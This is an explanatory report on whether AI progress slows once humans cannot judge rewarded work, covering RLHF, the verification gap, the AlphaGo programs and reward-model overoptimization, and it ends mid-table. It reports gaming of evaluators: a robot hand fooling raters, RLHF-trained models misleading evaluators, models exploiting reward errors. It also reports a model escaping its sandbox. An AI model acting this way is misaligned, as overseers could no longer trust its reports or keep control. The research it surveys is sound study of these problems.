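# Whether AI progress slows when people can no longer judge the work being rewarded

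## How training depends on telling good work from bad

Companies that build AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude improve them partly by reward. The system produces an answer, the answer gets a score, and the training software adjusts the system to produce high-scoring kinds of answers more often. Something has to determine the score, whether a person, a computer program, another AI system, or a real-world result.

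Researchers disagree about whether this need for a judge limits AI progress. Some expect gains to slow or stop once AI systems produce work too hard for people to assess, because people can't reward improvements they don't recognise. Others expect progress to continue past human level, because machines can check some of the work, AI systems can judge more of it, and skill gained on problems people can assess may carry over to problems they can't.

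### From raw text to scored answers

A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which developers feed the model an enormous body of text and it learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, says this stage involves billions or trillions of examples and takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Nobody grades the model's predictions at this stage, because the text already shows which token comes next.

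The result, a base model, does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, shows this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order about faith-based organizations and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

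Supervised fine-tuning accounts for part of that change. Developers collect demonstrations, meaning questions paired with good answers, and continue the same next-word training on those alone. But whoever writes a demonstration has to be able to do the task. Leike, Krueger and colleagues noted in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that such training typically doesn't lead to performance far above the human level.

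Reinforcement learning asks less of the person, who only has to recognise good work. The model (the "policy" in the jargon, meaning the thing that chooses what to output) receives a question and produces several answers. Each answer gets a score, the reward signal. The algorithm then changes the model's internal numbers so that the better answers become more probable and the worse ones less so, and the cycle starts again. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, set out the arithmetic of one widely used version, in which answer $i$ with score $r_i$ gets a weight, or advantage, of

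$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over all the answers to that question. Say the model answers eight times, and the two right answers score 1 while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets roughly +1.73 and each wrong one roughly −0.58. Training pushes towards the former and away from the latter.

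If a judge can't tell the same eight answers apart and gives them all the same score, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A judge who scores at random pushes the model in directions that tend to cancel out. A judge who makes a consistent mistake, such as favoring confident prose, does more damage, because the same calculation then trains the model to write more confidently whether or not its answers are more correct.

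It is unclear how much of a model's ability depends on these scores. Lambert reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that made reasoning by reinforcement learning famous, used about 147,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, compared with 2.8 million to pretrain its base model. According to what Lambert calls the elicitation theory, the later stages of training mostly draw out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. If so, a shortage of judges would matter less than it seems. But Lambert thinks the theory is likely to hold only for lighter training recipes, and the share of computing that goes to reinforcement learning has grown since R1. The *International AI Safety Report* also finds that recent gains have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from letting models compute for longer when they answer.

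### Where a score can come from

The simplest way to judge answers is to have a person read each one, but this is rarely practical. Leike and colleagues pointed out that a program could take weeks of playing time to learn a single Atari game, which involves far too many moves for anyone to grade.

Developers usually get around this with a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which one a person would prefer. That model can then score any text. Training the first model to get high scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert credits with much of ChatGPT's success. But the score only approximates what people want, and training too hard on it leads to overoptimization, where the score keeps rising while the true quality falls.

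A program can also do the scoring, by comparing a final answer with a key or running code against a set of tests. Researchers call this a verifiable reward, and its growing use since late 2024 has changed the dispute considerably. When a program can't score the answer, developers can have another language model grade it against written criteria. They can also base the score on the outcome of the agent's actions, such as whether it won a game or moved a file to the right folder.

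Yang and colleagues also describe methods that use no outside judge and reward a model for being certain or for giving the same answer many times. These methods require few resources, but a model that is consistently wrong will score well. The survey warns more generally that scores become easier to exploit as they rely less on independent evidence.

In each of these cases, a person still wrote the answer key, the tests or the judging criteria, but no longer has to look at each new piece of work. The dispute is about how far that earlier effort can be relied on to judge new work.

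### Checking against doing

Training by reward can make a model better at a task than its judge only if checking the work is easier than doing it. Researchers call this difference in difficulty the generation–verification gap, and it varies greatly from task to task.

Writing a fast program to sort lists takes some skill, but anyone can test it on a thousand lists in seconds, using another, trivial program to confirm that each list comes out in order with nothing lost.

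A long mathematical proof is harder to check, and experts may need months. They can shorten the work by writing the proof in a formal language that a program such as Lean checks line by line, though someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian press report, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, that a research version of Claude had helped to produce. The report adds that the Lean community said it had formally verified the proof. If the result holds up, the proof was far harder to find than to check.

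A model can draft a ten-year economic policy in a minute, but the evidence on whether it worked arrives a decade later. Even then, economists will argue about it, because they can't observe what would have happened in the same country without the policy.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) observes that anyone who can check a solution can also, in a sense, find one, by proposing candidates and testing each until one passes. The gap between checking and solving is therefore the amount of searching required, which is large for a sudoku and negligible for a choice between two options. Whether a clever method can always avoid the search is the P versus NP question, which remains open. The paper also argues, informally, that creative work widens the gap, because a new story must be both good and unlike existing stories, and the need to be different rules out the candidates that are easiest to find.

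Evaluating work can also be as hard as producing it, or harder. Leike and colleagues, who made "evaluation is easier than production" an explicit assumption of their research plan, conceded that it fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer means working it out again. They thought that also asking for an explanation would make evaluation easier than production again. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains how evaluation can be harder. If a question has exactly one right answer, anyone who can solve it can check an answer by comparing it with their own. This doesn't work when there are many right answers, and a producer needs to find only one clear example, while a checker has to judge every borderline case. For example, anyone can multiply two large primes, but nobody knows a quick way to confirm from the product alone that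 it has exactly two prime factors.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an influential essay, gives more everyday examples, such as an essay that takes longer to fact-check than to write. It adds that people can make checking easier by preparing in advance, as when an answer key spares them from marking a competition problem from scratch. The essay then proposes a "law": the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The ideal task has an agreed right answer and a check that takes seconds, can be run on many answers at once, tracks quality closely and shows how good each answer is. As evidence, the essay says that most AI benchmarks meet nearly all these conditions and that AI has solved most of those benchmarks so far. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as the essay notes, a benchmark that failed the conditions would struggle to become popular,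 so tasks that are hard to check seldom get into the sample.

Language models also show a gap between recognising and producing correct answers, which matters if they are to act as judges. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight small open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models could recognise a correct fact before they could produce it, and later training on other things weakened recognition less than production. When a fact was changed, though, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. The study tested only single facts, so it is limited evidence about judging a proof or a plan, but it does show that a model can seem to be a good checker and still accept an answer that is out of date.

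### Why a judge may fail

Work can be too hard to judge for at least three reasons. One is that the judge may lack the skill, as most people do with a research-level proof. Yang and colleagues expect human evaluators to need a model's help in finding errors once tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty.

A judge may also have the skill but lack the time. A competent programmer can review a thousand lines of code, but not the output of ten thousand agents working overnight. Money, more reviewers and automation all help.

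Some work is slow to judge because its results take time to appear. The *verifier's law* essay gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test on a population. A smarter judge might predict the outcome better, but would have to wait just as long to see it. At the other extreme, Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes an AI system playing potentially billions of rounds of a video game, each scored as soon as it ends.

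So an argument based on the limits of human judges applies fully when judges lack the skill to evaluate the work, partly when they lack the time, and hardly at all when they have to wait for results, because a superhuman judge would have to wait too. Many tasks that come up in the dispute, including the economic policy, combine all three problems.

### What "slowdown" could mean

Forecasters who agree that judging will become a problem can still expect quite different things. Suppose that without the problem three successive jumps in ability would take 12, 6 and 3 months. The figures are invented, but they keep the possibilities apart:

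| Outcome | Months for each jump |
|---|---|
| No effect | 12, 6, 3 |
| Plateau | 12, then no further jump |
| One-time delay | 18, 6, 3 |
| Permanently lower rate | 18, 9, 4.5 |
| Split by field | 12, 6, 3 in checkable work; 24, 24, 24 elsewhere |

The *International AI Safety Report* includes OECD scenarios for 2030 that distinguish a stall in AI progress from a slowdown. The comparison for a stall is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The comparison for a slowdown is antibiotic discovery, which continued after its golden era of the 1940s to 1960s, but with the easy discoveries already made. The OECD considers both scenarios plausible, along with continued and accelerating progress.

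A delay and a lower rate are easier to confuse. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) has an example of each, both set in a software intelligence explosion, a hypothesized period in which AI systems speed up AI research without needing more hardware. The delay occurs when AI systems invent new techniques and have no large body of human writing to learn them from. Making up for that takes extra time, but only until training methods can cope with unfamiliar ideas. The lower rate comes from the human-quality ceiling, the best training data that can be drawn from human experts and their work. Above it, AI systems have to construct better examples themselves, and every later step is harder by about the same proportion. Each step might take 50% longer, as in the fourth row of the table, and progress would still accelerate.

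If progress differs by field, whether AI "has slowed" depends on the field. The *verifier's law* essay predicts such a "jagged edge", with AI much stronger at checkable tasks. Someone who follows mathematics benchmarks would then see no slowdown, even though progress toward sound economic advice might have slowed considerably.

Other causes, such as a shortage of pretraining text, can produce the same curves. *A Stargate for Data*, a newsletter essay, puts the useful public stock of human writing at about 300 trillion tokens. More text would ease that shortage but would not give anyone a way to grade a ten-year policy. Reliable checks can partly make up for missing text, though, because model outputs that pass them can serve as new training data. Gains from one source can also hide a slowdown from another. Forethought believes that limited internet text made progress in 2025 slower than it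 would have been with more text, while reinforcement learning kept the overall pace up.

Developers may also slow down on purpose. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks.

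## Game programs that passed human level without human judges, 2016–2018

The oldest evidence that AI can improve beyond its human judges comes from board games. DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, built a program that learned Go partly from human games, then built stronger ones that trained without any. No person played well enough to judge which of the later programs' moves were good.

### AlphaGo began with human games

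In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that players have about 250 legal moves per turn over about 150 turns, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. A program can't examine every continuation, so it has to estimate which moves are worth examining and which positions are good.

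AlphaGo got that sense first by imitation. DeepMind trained a neural network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's next move. It was right 57.0% of the time on games it hadn't seen, while the best earlier program managed 44.4%. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and the only reward came at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training changed the network's internal numbers, $\rho$, according to

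$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

where $p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the network gave to the move it played in position $s_t$, and $z_t$ is the result of the game. Every move in a won game becomes more probable, including the bad ones, and every move in a lost game less so. This is crude, but over enough games good moves turn up more often on the winning side. The network that came out of this process beat the purely imitative one in more than 80% of their games.

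Human games were still useful. The finished program, AlphaGo, combined its networks with a search through possible continuations. The network trained to imitate human moves was better at suggesting moves to search than the stronger network trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues presumed that this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

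### AlphaGo Zero taught itself

In October 2017 DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. The network takes in the board and outputs a probability for each move, $p$, and an estimate of who will win, $v$.
2. A search runs 1,600 simulations from that position. It favors moves that the network considers probable, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves it has rarely tried. The share of visits each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, $\pi$, which usually point to much stronger moves than $p$.
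3. The program picks a move using $\pi$, then does the same for the other side, and so on until the game ends. The rules determine the winner, $z$.
4. Training adjusts the network so that $p$ comes closer to $\pi$ and $v$ comes closer to $z$. The improved network then guides the next round of searches.

The quantity that training minimizes in the fourth step is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

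The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. The third keeps the network's internal numbers, $\theta$, small, which makes the network less likely to memorize particular games.

Suppose the network gives some corner move a probability of 5%, but the search finds that it leads to good positions and spends half its visits there. Training pushes the 5% towards 50%. The next search starts from the better guess and can spend its effort looking further ahead. (These figures are invented.)

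The search therefore gives the network a better player to copy, however good the network already is. DeepMind measured the difference at the end of training on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The final network scored 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. But the search depends on the network's estimates of who is winning, so it would pass on any consistent errors in them. Training corrects these estimates using the actual result of each game. Researchers later proposed similar loops for AI judges, in which each generation helps train a better one, though most of the work these judges would assess has no final result like a game's.

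After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played better than the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. This network won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program that had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. Master used the same learning method but started from human games and relied on hand-designed descriptions of the board, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

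In a separate experiment, Silver and colleagues trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design purely to predict human moves, then compared it with the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The human-trained network predicted 54.3% of professional players' moves, and AlphaGo Zero's predicted 49.0%. Yet AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training. Ranking the two networks by how often they agreed with professionals would therefore have put the weaker player first.

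AlphaGo Zero also worked out several of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer variations nobody had known. A professional grading its moves one at a time might well have marked the new variations down. It was also surprisingly late to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

### The same method in chess and shogi

AlphaZero applied a more general version of the loop to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, training a separate network for each game. This required few changes. For example, the network predicted the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess and shogi games can end in draws.

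Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, first reported 100 chess games against Stockfish, a champion program, at one minute a move. AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest. A year later Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, gave results from longer games and a much longer match:

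| Game | Training time | Time to overtake an earlier champion | Final match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 2 hours (Elmo) | won 91.2% of games against Elmo |
| Go | 13 days | 30 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | won 61% of games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

The training times were short in large part because DeepMind used 5,000 specialized chips to generate the practice games. Nine hours of chess training therefore used about 45,000 chip-hours, and the Go run used more than 1.5 million.

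Chess programs had been improving beyond human level long before AlphaZero, and people did much of the design. Stockfish and its predecessors evaluated positions using features that strong players and programmers had written and tuned by hand. These people could tell whether a new version was better by playing it against the old one, even though they could not beat either version themselves.

### How long programs took to cross the human range

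AlphaGo Zero's 36 hours describe one training run, which came after decades of research. AI Impacts, a group that studies the history and future of AI progress, asked how long the whole field took to get from a human beginner's level to that of the best players. The answer depends heavily on which events count as the start and the end:

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, a program rated about 800 | 2006, Rybka rated 2902 | about 49 |
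| Draughts | 1956, a program shown on television | 1994, Chinook's match with the world champion | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987, from informed guesses | 2017, AlphaGo and its successor | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998, the first bots | 2018, AlphaStar beats a professional | about 21 |
| ImageNet (naming objects in photos) | 2012, better than untrained volunteers | 2015, better than a trained annotator | 3 |

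*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) dates the top of the human range being passed to 2006, when a program's rating first exceeded the highest any human had reached. That is nine years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match didn't show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. The date when programs entered the human range is less well supported, because it comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find.

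Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, had a similar problem with AlphaGo's May 2017 victory over Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. She therefore used the version DeepMind revealed that October, which won 89 of 100 games against the May version. She reasoned that if the May version could beat Ke Jie in more than 11% of games, the October version should beat him in more than half.

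The endpoints for draughts and StarCraft are less certain. Chinook drew six games with Marion Tinsley before he withdrew with pancreatic cancer, and it never won a match against him. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) concludes only that the program was close to the best human, and warns that its data are somewhat unreliable. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) uses as its endpoint a win over a strong professional who seems to have placed 13th in that year's championship circuit. Its dates also span two games, since the early bots played the original StarCraft and AlphaStar played the sequel.

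Progress continued past the best human level in all of these cases. The top chess program's rating rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in July 2020, while the highest human rating on record was 2882. Draughts reached a limit of sorts in 2007, when researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, but that limit comes from the game, not from human ability. On ImageNet, accuracy kept rising after 2015, though more slowly. Some slowing was inevitable because the best program's error rate was already only about 4.5%.

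ImageNet is closer than chess to the disputed kind of work, because people supplied the correct answers. The human benchmark in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) is the better of two practised annotators, who had an error rate of 5.1%. A program trained on human labels can make fewer mistakes than a careful individual. Doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from images, and programs took about ten years to go from just below expert level to expert level at this task, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*. The right answer was typically the pooled opinion of several experts. A program can beat each of those experts and still get no credit for being right where the whole panel is wrong. These two cases show that a program can outperform an individual judge, but they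 can't show whether it can outperform the combined judgment used to score it.

### What the rules of a game provide

Some people drew sweeping conclusions from AlphaGo Zero. Future of Life Institute's *DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero Becomes Go Champion Without Human Assistance* quotes DeepMind describing the method as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* claimed that the breakthrough "removes a primary limit on how smart machines can become". Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes a more careful comment from the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who said the result suggested that AI systems based on reinforcement learning can perform much better than ones that rely on human expertise.

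The game results refute one version of the slowdown argument, that a system can't get much better than the people who might teach it. A system can pass human level as long as the reward keeps tracking real quality. But AlphaGo Zero still depended on people for the reward. Silver and colleagues write that they gave it "perfect knowledge of the game rules." The program could compute which moves were legal and exactly what position each would produce, so it could try out a plan before making a move. It could also determine who had won any finished game.

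Go is an extreme case of the generation–verification gap. Choosing a good move is so hard that the best professionals couldn't reliably grade AlphaGo Zero's, but a short program can score a finished board, and scoring gets no harder as the players improve. The score also arrives quickly, since a 150-move game takes about a minute at 0.4 seconds a move. DeepMind still had to choose the scoring rules carefully. Under the usual human rules, the score is not well defined if play stops before the players have settled their boundaries, so DeepMind trained with a version that a computer can apply to any final position.

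Playing against itself also gave the program an opponent of the right strength at every stage. One side wins each game of Go and the other loses, so every game gives the program something to learn from. This is less true of chess, where games can be drawn. Two business plans can compete in the same way only if someone or something can judge which is better.

Open-ended work usually lacks most of what these game programs relied on. A company planning a product has no complete list of possible actions, no exact simulator of its customers, and often no agreement about what would count as success. Silver and colleagues wrote that their approach applies most directly to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides can see everything. StarCraft doesn't meet the second condition, because it hides much of the map from each player, but it still has a clear winner. Silver and Richard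 Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, later argued for basing rewards on measurable results in the world, which would extend the method beyond games if the measurements were good enough.

DeepMind researchers still treat the wider question as open. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress will soon plateau near human level. Their team includes Thore Graepel, who worked on all three game programs. They think systems may overcome a shortage of good training data by learning from their own interactions, in simulation and in the real world. The game programs are strong evidence that this can work in an exact simulation with an exact score, but much weaker evidence for settings that have neither.

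To save computing time during training, AlphaGo Zero resigned games once it estimated that it had almost certainly lost, so the program's estimate replaced the exact result. DeepMind therefore made it play 10% of games to the end regardless, and set the resignation threshold so that it would give up fewer than 5% of the games it could still have won. DeepMind could safely use the estimates in place of the real score because it could always check them against that score.

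## The case for a slowdown, built on training from human ratings

Chatbot developers turned to human ratings because most of what people ask for, such as advice, summaries and plans, has no clear outcome to check, unlike a finished game. By 2023, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was the central method for refining leading language models. The argument that AI progress will slow is strongest when applied to this method.

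### The argument in four steps

1. Training by reward improves a model's work only while the reward tracks the quality of that work.
2. For open-ended work the reward rests on human judgment, whether people rate each answer or a reward model imitates their ratings.
3. People don't get better at judging as the models get better at working.
4. So the gains shrink as the models' work nears the limit of what people can judge, and past that limit they stop.

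In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk from his time at OpenAI, Leike (2023) drew one line for the difficulty of the tasks AI systems take on, which rises as the systems improve, and another for the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate, which stays flat. He expected RLHF to start failing around the point where the lines cross. His example was a model that writes an entire code base, in which people would miss many subtle bugs, as they already do in each other's code.

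Leike was writing about keeping AI systems under control. He predicted that supervision would fail, but he didn't say the systems would stop improving. A model trained on bad ratings might become more capable and less trustworthy at the same time, for example by getting better at writing code that looks right. The slowdown argument adds the claim that useful ability stops growing once the ratings stop tracking it.

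The slowdown also needn't start at human level. Leike pointed out that shoppers can tell which smartphone they prefer without being able to build one. If people can judge work that is much better than any they could produce, a model could pass human level at a task long before its progress slowed. How long depends on the generation–verification gap for that task.

There is good evidence that people judge difficult work poorly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) sorts the problems with RLHF into "tractable" ones, which developers could fix while still using RLHF, and "fundamental" ones, which would require a different method. The paper calls it fundamental that people evaluate hard tasks badly and that models can mislead them. In one experiment it cites, evaluators with unlimited time missed over half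 of the critical errors in a model's summaries. In another, people overlooked security holes that an AI coding assistant had introduced.

Casper and colleagues counted carelessness as a tractable problem, along with cases where raters can't see enough. In one such case, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object using ratings from people who watched flat images. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, because raters then couldn't tell that it wasn't approaching the object. A second camera angle might have solved this, but seeing more wouldn't help a rater who can see a whole proof and can't follow it.

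Scientific research is a hard case for training from human ratings. In 2022 some researchers thought it plausible that developers could train a model to do science from start to finish mainly by having people rate its work on many different tasks. A machine-learning PhD student at Cambridge put the chance at approximately zero. A scientist has to judge which hypotheses, experiments and papers are good, and on those tasks people struggle to give good feedback, successes are rare, and one attempt can take a very long time. One reply was that a similar argument in 2017 would have ruled out many things language models could do by 2022, and that in fields such as mathematics checking can be much easier than solving. The student answered that this reply could be used against any claim that AI needs a breakthrough. The estimate was about training built on human ratings, so later successes with other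 kinds of reward don't directly test it.

### Random mistakes and consistent ones

Random mistakes tend to cancel out, but it takes extra labels to cancel them. Suppose people compare pairs of answers. Record +1 when they pick the better answer and −1 when they pick the worse. If a share $e$ of the labels flip at random, the average label is

$$(1-e)(+1) + e(-1) = 1 - 2e$$

so the signal shrinks to $1-2e$ of its former size. The scatter in the labels stays about the same, because each comparison gives only a weak hint about what makes answers good in general. Scatter averages out with the square root of the number of labels, so to learn as much as before a developer needs $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many.

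| Labels flipped at random | Signal left | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times as many |
| 30% | 40% | 6 times as many |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times as many |
| 50% | none | no number is enough |

Rater errors could slow progress even if they aren't biased. As tasks get harder and raters get closer to guessing, the number of labels needed for each improvement rises steeply. An increase in the error rate from 30% to 45% multiplies that number by 16. But until the error rate reaches 50%, a developer who can pay for more labels can keep improving the model.

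More labels don't correct consistent mistakes. Suppose raters judge 90% of pairs correctly, but in the other 10% they always prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. The error rate is the same as in the first row of the table, but a reward model trained on these labels learns to score the confident answer higher in such pairs, and more data reinforces this. Hiring more raters doesn't help if they share the preference, and Casper and colleagues note that different raters' mistakes can be correlated.

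*NL-PAC* (2026), a theoretical paper on ambiguous supervision, quantifies the damage. Suppose a model might learn either of two rules, "prefer correct answers" or "prefer answers that look correct to a rater", and let $D$ be the share of cases on which they disagree. If the labels fit both rules equally well, no learning method can guarantee an error below $D/2$ whichever rule the developer wanted. If the rules disagree on 20% of cases, choosing between them by coin toss gives an expected error of 10%, and more labels of the same kind won't reduce it. If the raters' labels always follow the second rule, a model that learns from them perfectly is wrong on all 20%.

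### Training too hard on a reward model

A reward model copies its raters imperfectly, and the harder developers train against the copy, the more its errors matter.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (a network's adjustable numbers) in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of those labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected or trained for answers that the smaller models scored highly. Throughout, they also scored the same answers with the large model and treated its score as the true quality.

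They needed a measure of how hard they had pushed, and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model before and after:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability after training. If training changes nothing, the divergence is zero. If the trained model always gives an answer that the original gave once in a hundred tries, the divergence is $\log 100$, or about 4.6.

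The simplest way to push is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks its favorite. This moves the answers by $D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - (n-1)/n$. Gao and colleagues found that true quality, counted from zero at the start, followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

The constant $a$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $b$ how fast the reward model's errors eat into the gain. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, figures chosen only for illustration, the law gives:

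| $d$ | KL divergence | Answers to choose from | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.8 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0.8 |
| 5 | 25 | about 200 billion | 0 |

Quality peaks at $d = 2.5$, and by $d = 5$ the gain is gone. Reaching $d = 5$ by sampling would take about 200 billion answers, which is impractical, but reinforcement learning changes the model itself and can move it much further. Gao and colleagues fitted a slightly different curve for reinforcement learning, $R(d) = d(a - b\log d)$, which also rises and then falls. They chose the form of the best-of-$n$ law from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then used it to successfully predict the results for up to 60,000.

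A better reward model moves the peak. In the best-of-$n$ law, the peak is at $d = a/2b$ and has height $a^2/4b$, so halving $b$ doubles both. In the experiments, the constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size, and larger reward models allowed higher true quality. More data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped a lot, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't help.

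Gao and colleagues also came close to testing the slowdown argument directly, by keeping the reward model fixed and making the policy larger. A policy with 6 billion parameters produced better answers from the start than one with 1.2 billion, but gained less from optimization. This is consistent with a fixed reward model being less useful for improving a better policy, although two sizes are weak evidence of a trend. The larger policy didn't exploit the reward model's errors any more than the smaller one, and answer quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy in both cases.

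Developers can avoid the fall after the peak by stopping training early or, as they often do, by penalizing the model for moving too far from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping early, and it didn't raise the peak. So in practice, a weak reward model is more likely to cause a plateau than a decline.

Random error in the scores can't by itself explain why quality fell. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, the expected gain in true quality for each extra point of score is

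$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the noise in the score varies as much as quality does, half of each extra point of score reflects real quality. That fraction is always above zero, so quality would keep rising, only more slowly than the score. Since measured quality fell, Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise had a different distribution from the one assumed or something other than noise was involved. Consistent errors that a model can exploit could explain the fall.

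Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve fits those methods too, with about half the error of a simple quadratic curve in the divergence. The paper used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) adds the amount of human data to the law. It finds that performance grows roughly as

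$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, training harder gains nothing without more comparisons. And more comparisons gain very little, because of the logarithm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 41%. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It describes improvement over a given starting model, so it doesn't rule out further gains for a developer who starts again from a better one.

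In all these experiments a model supplied the "true" quality, so they measure what is lost when a reward model copies a judge, not the limits of the judge. Developers can also correct the reward model's errors by collecting ratings of the newest answers from the model being trained and then training a new reward model, and in practice they do this repeatedly. But this works only while the raters can still tell good answers from bad.

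### Raters who approve wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can learn to mislead the people who rate them. It compared models before and after ordinary RLHF, without encouraging them to deceive anyone.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, each had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but most people couldn't read it all in that time. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and 10 students with Python experience each had 10 minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF,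 and they earned more for correct decisions.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model once with a reward model built from ratings of similar arguments and once with a general-purpose one built from public votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. The students checked programs similarly, usually with two or three simple tests of their own.

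| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
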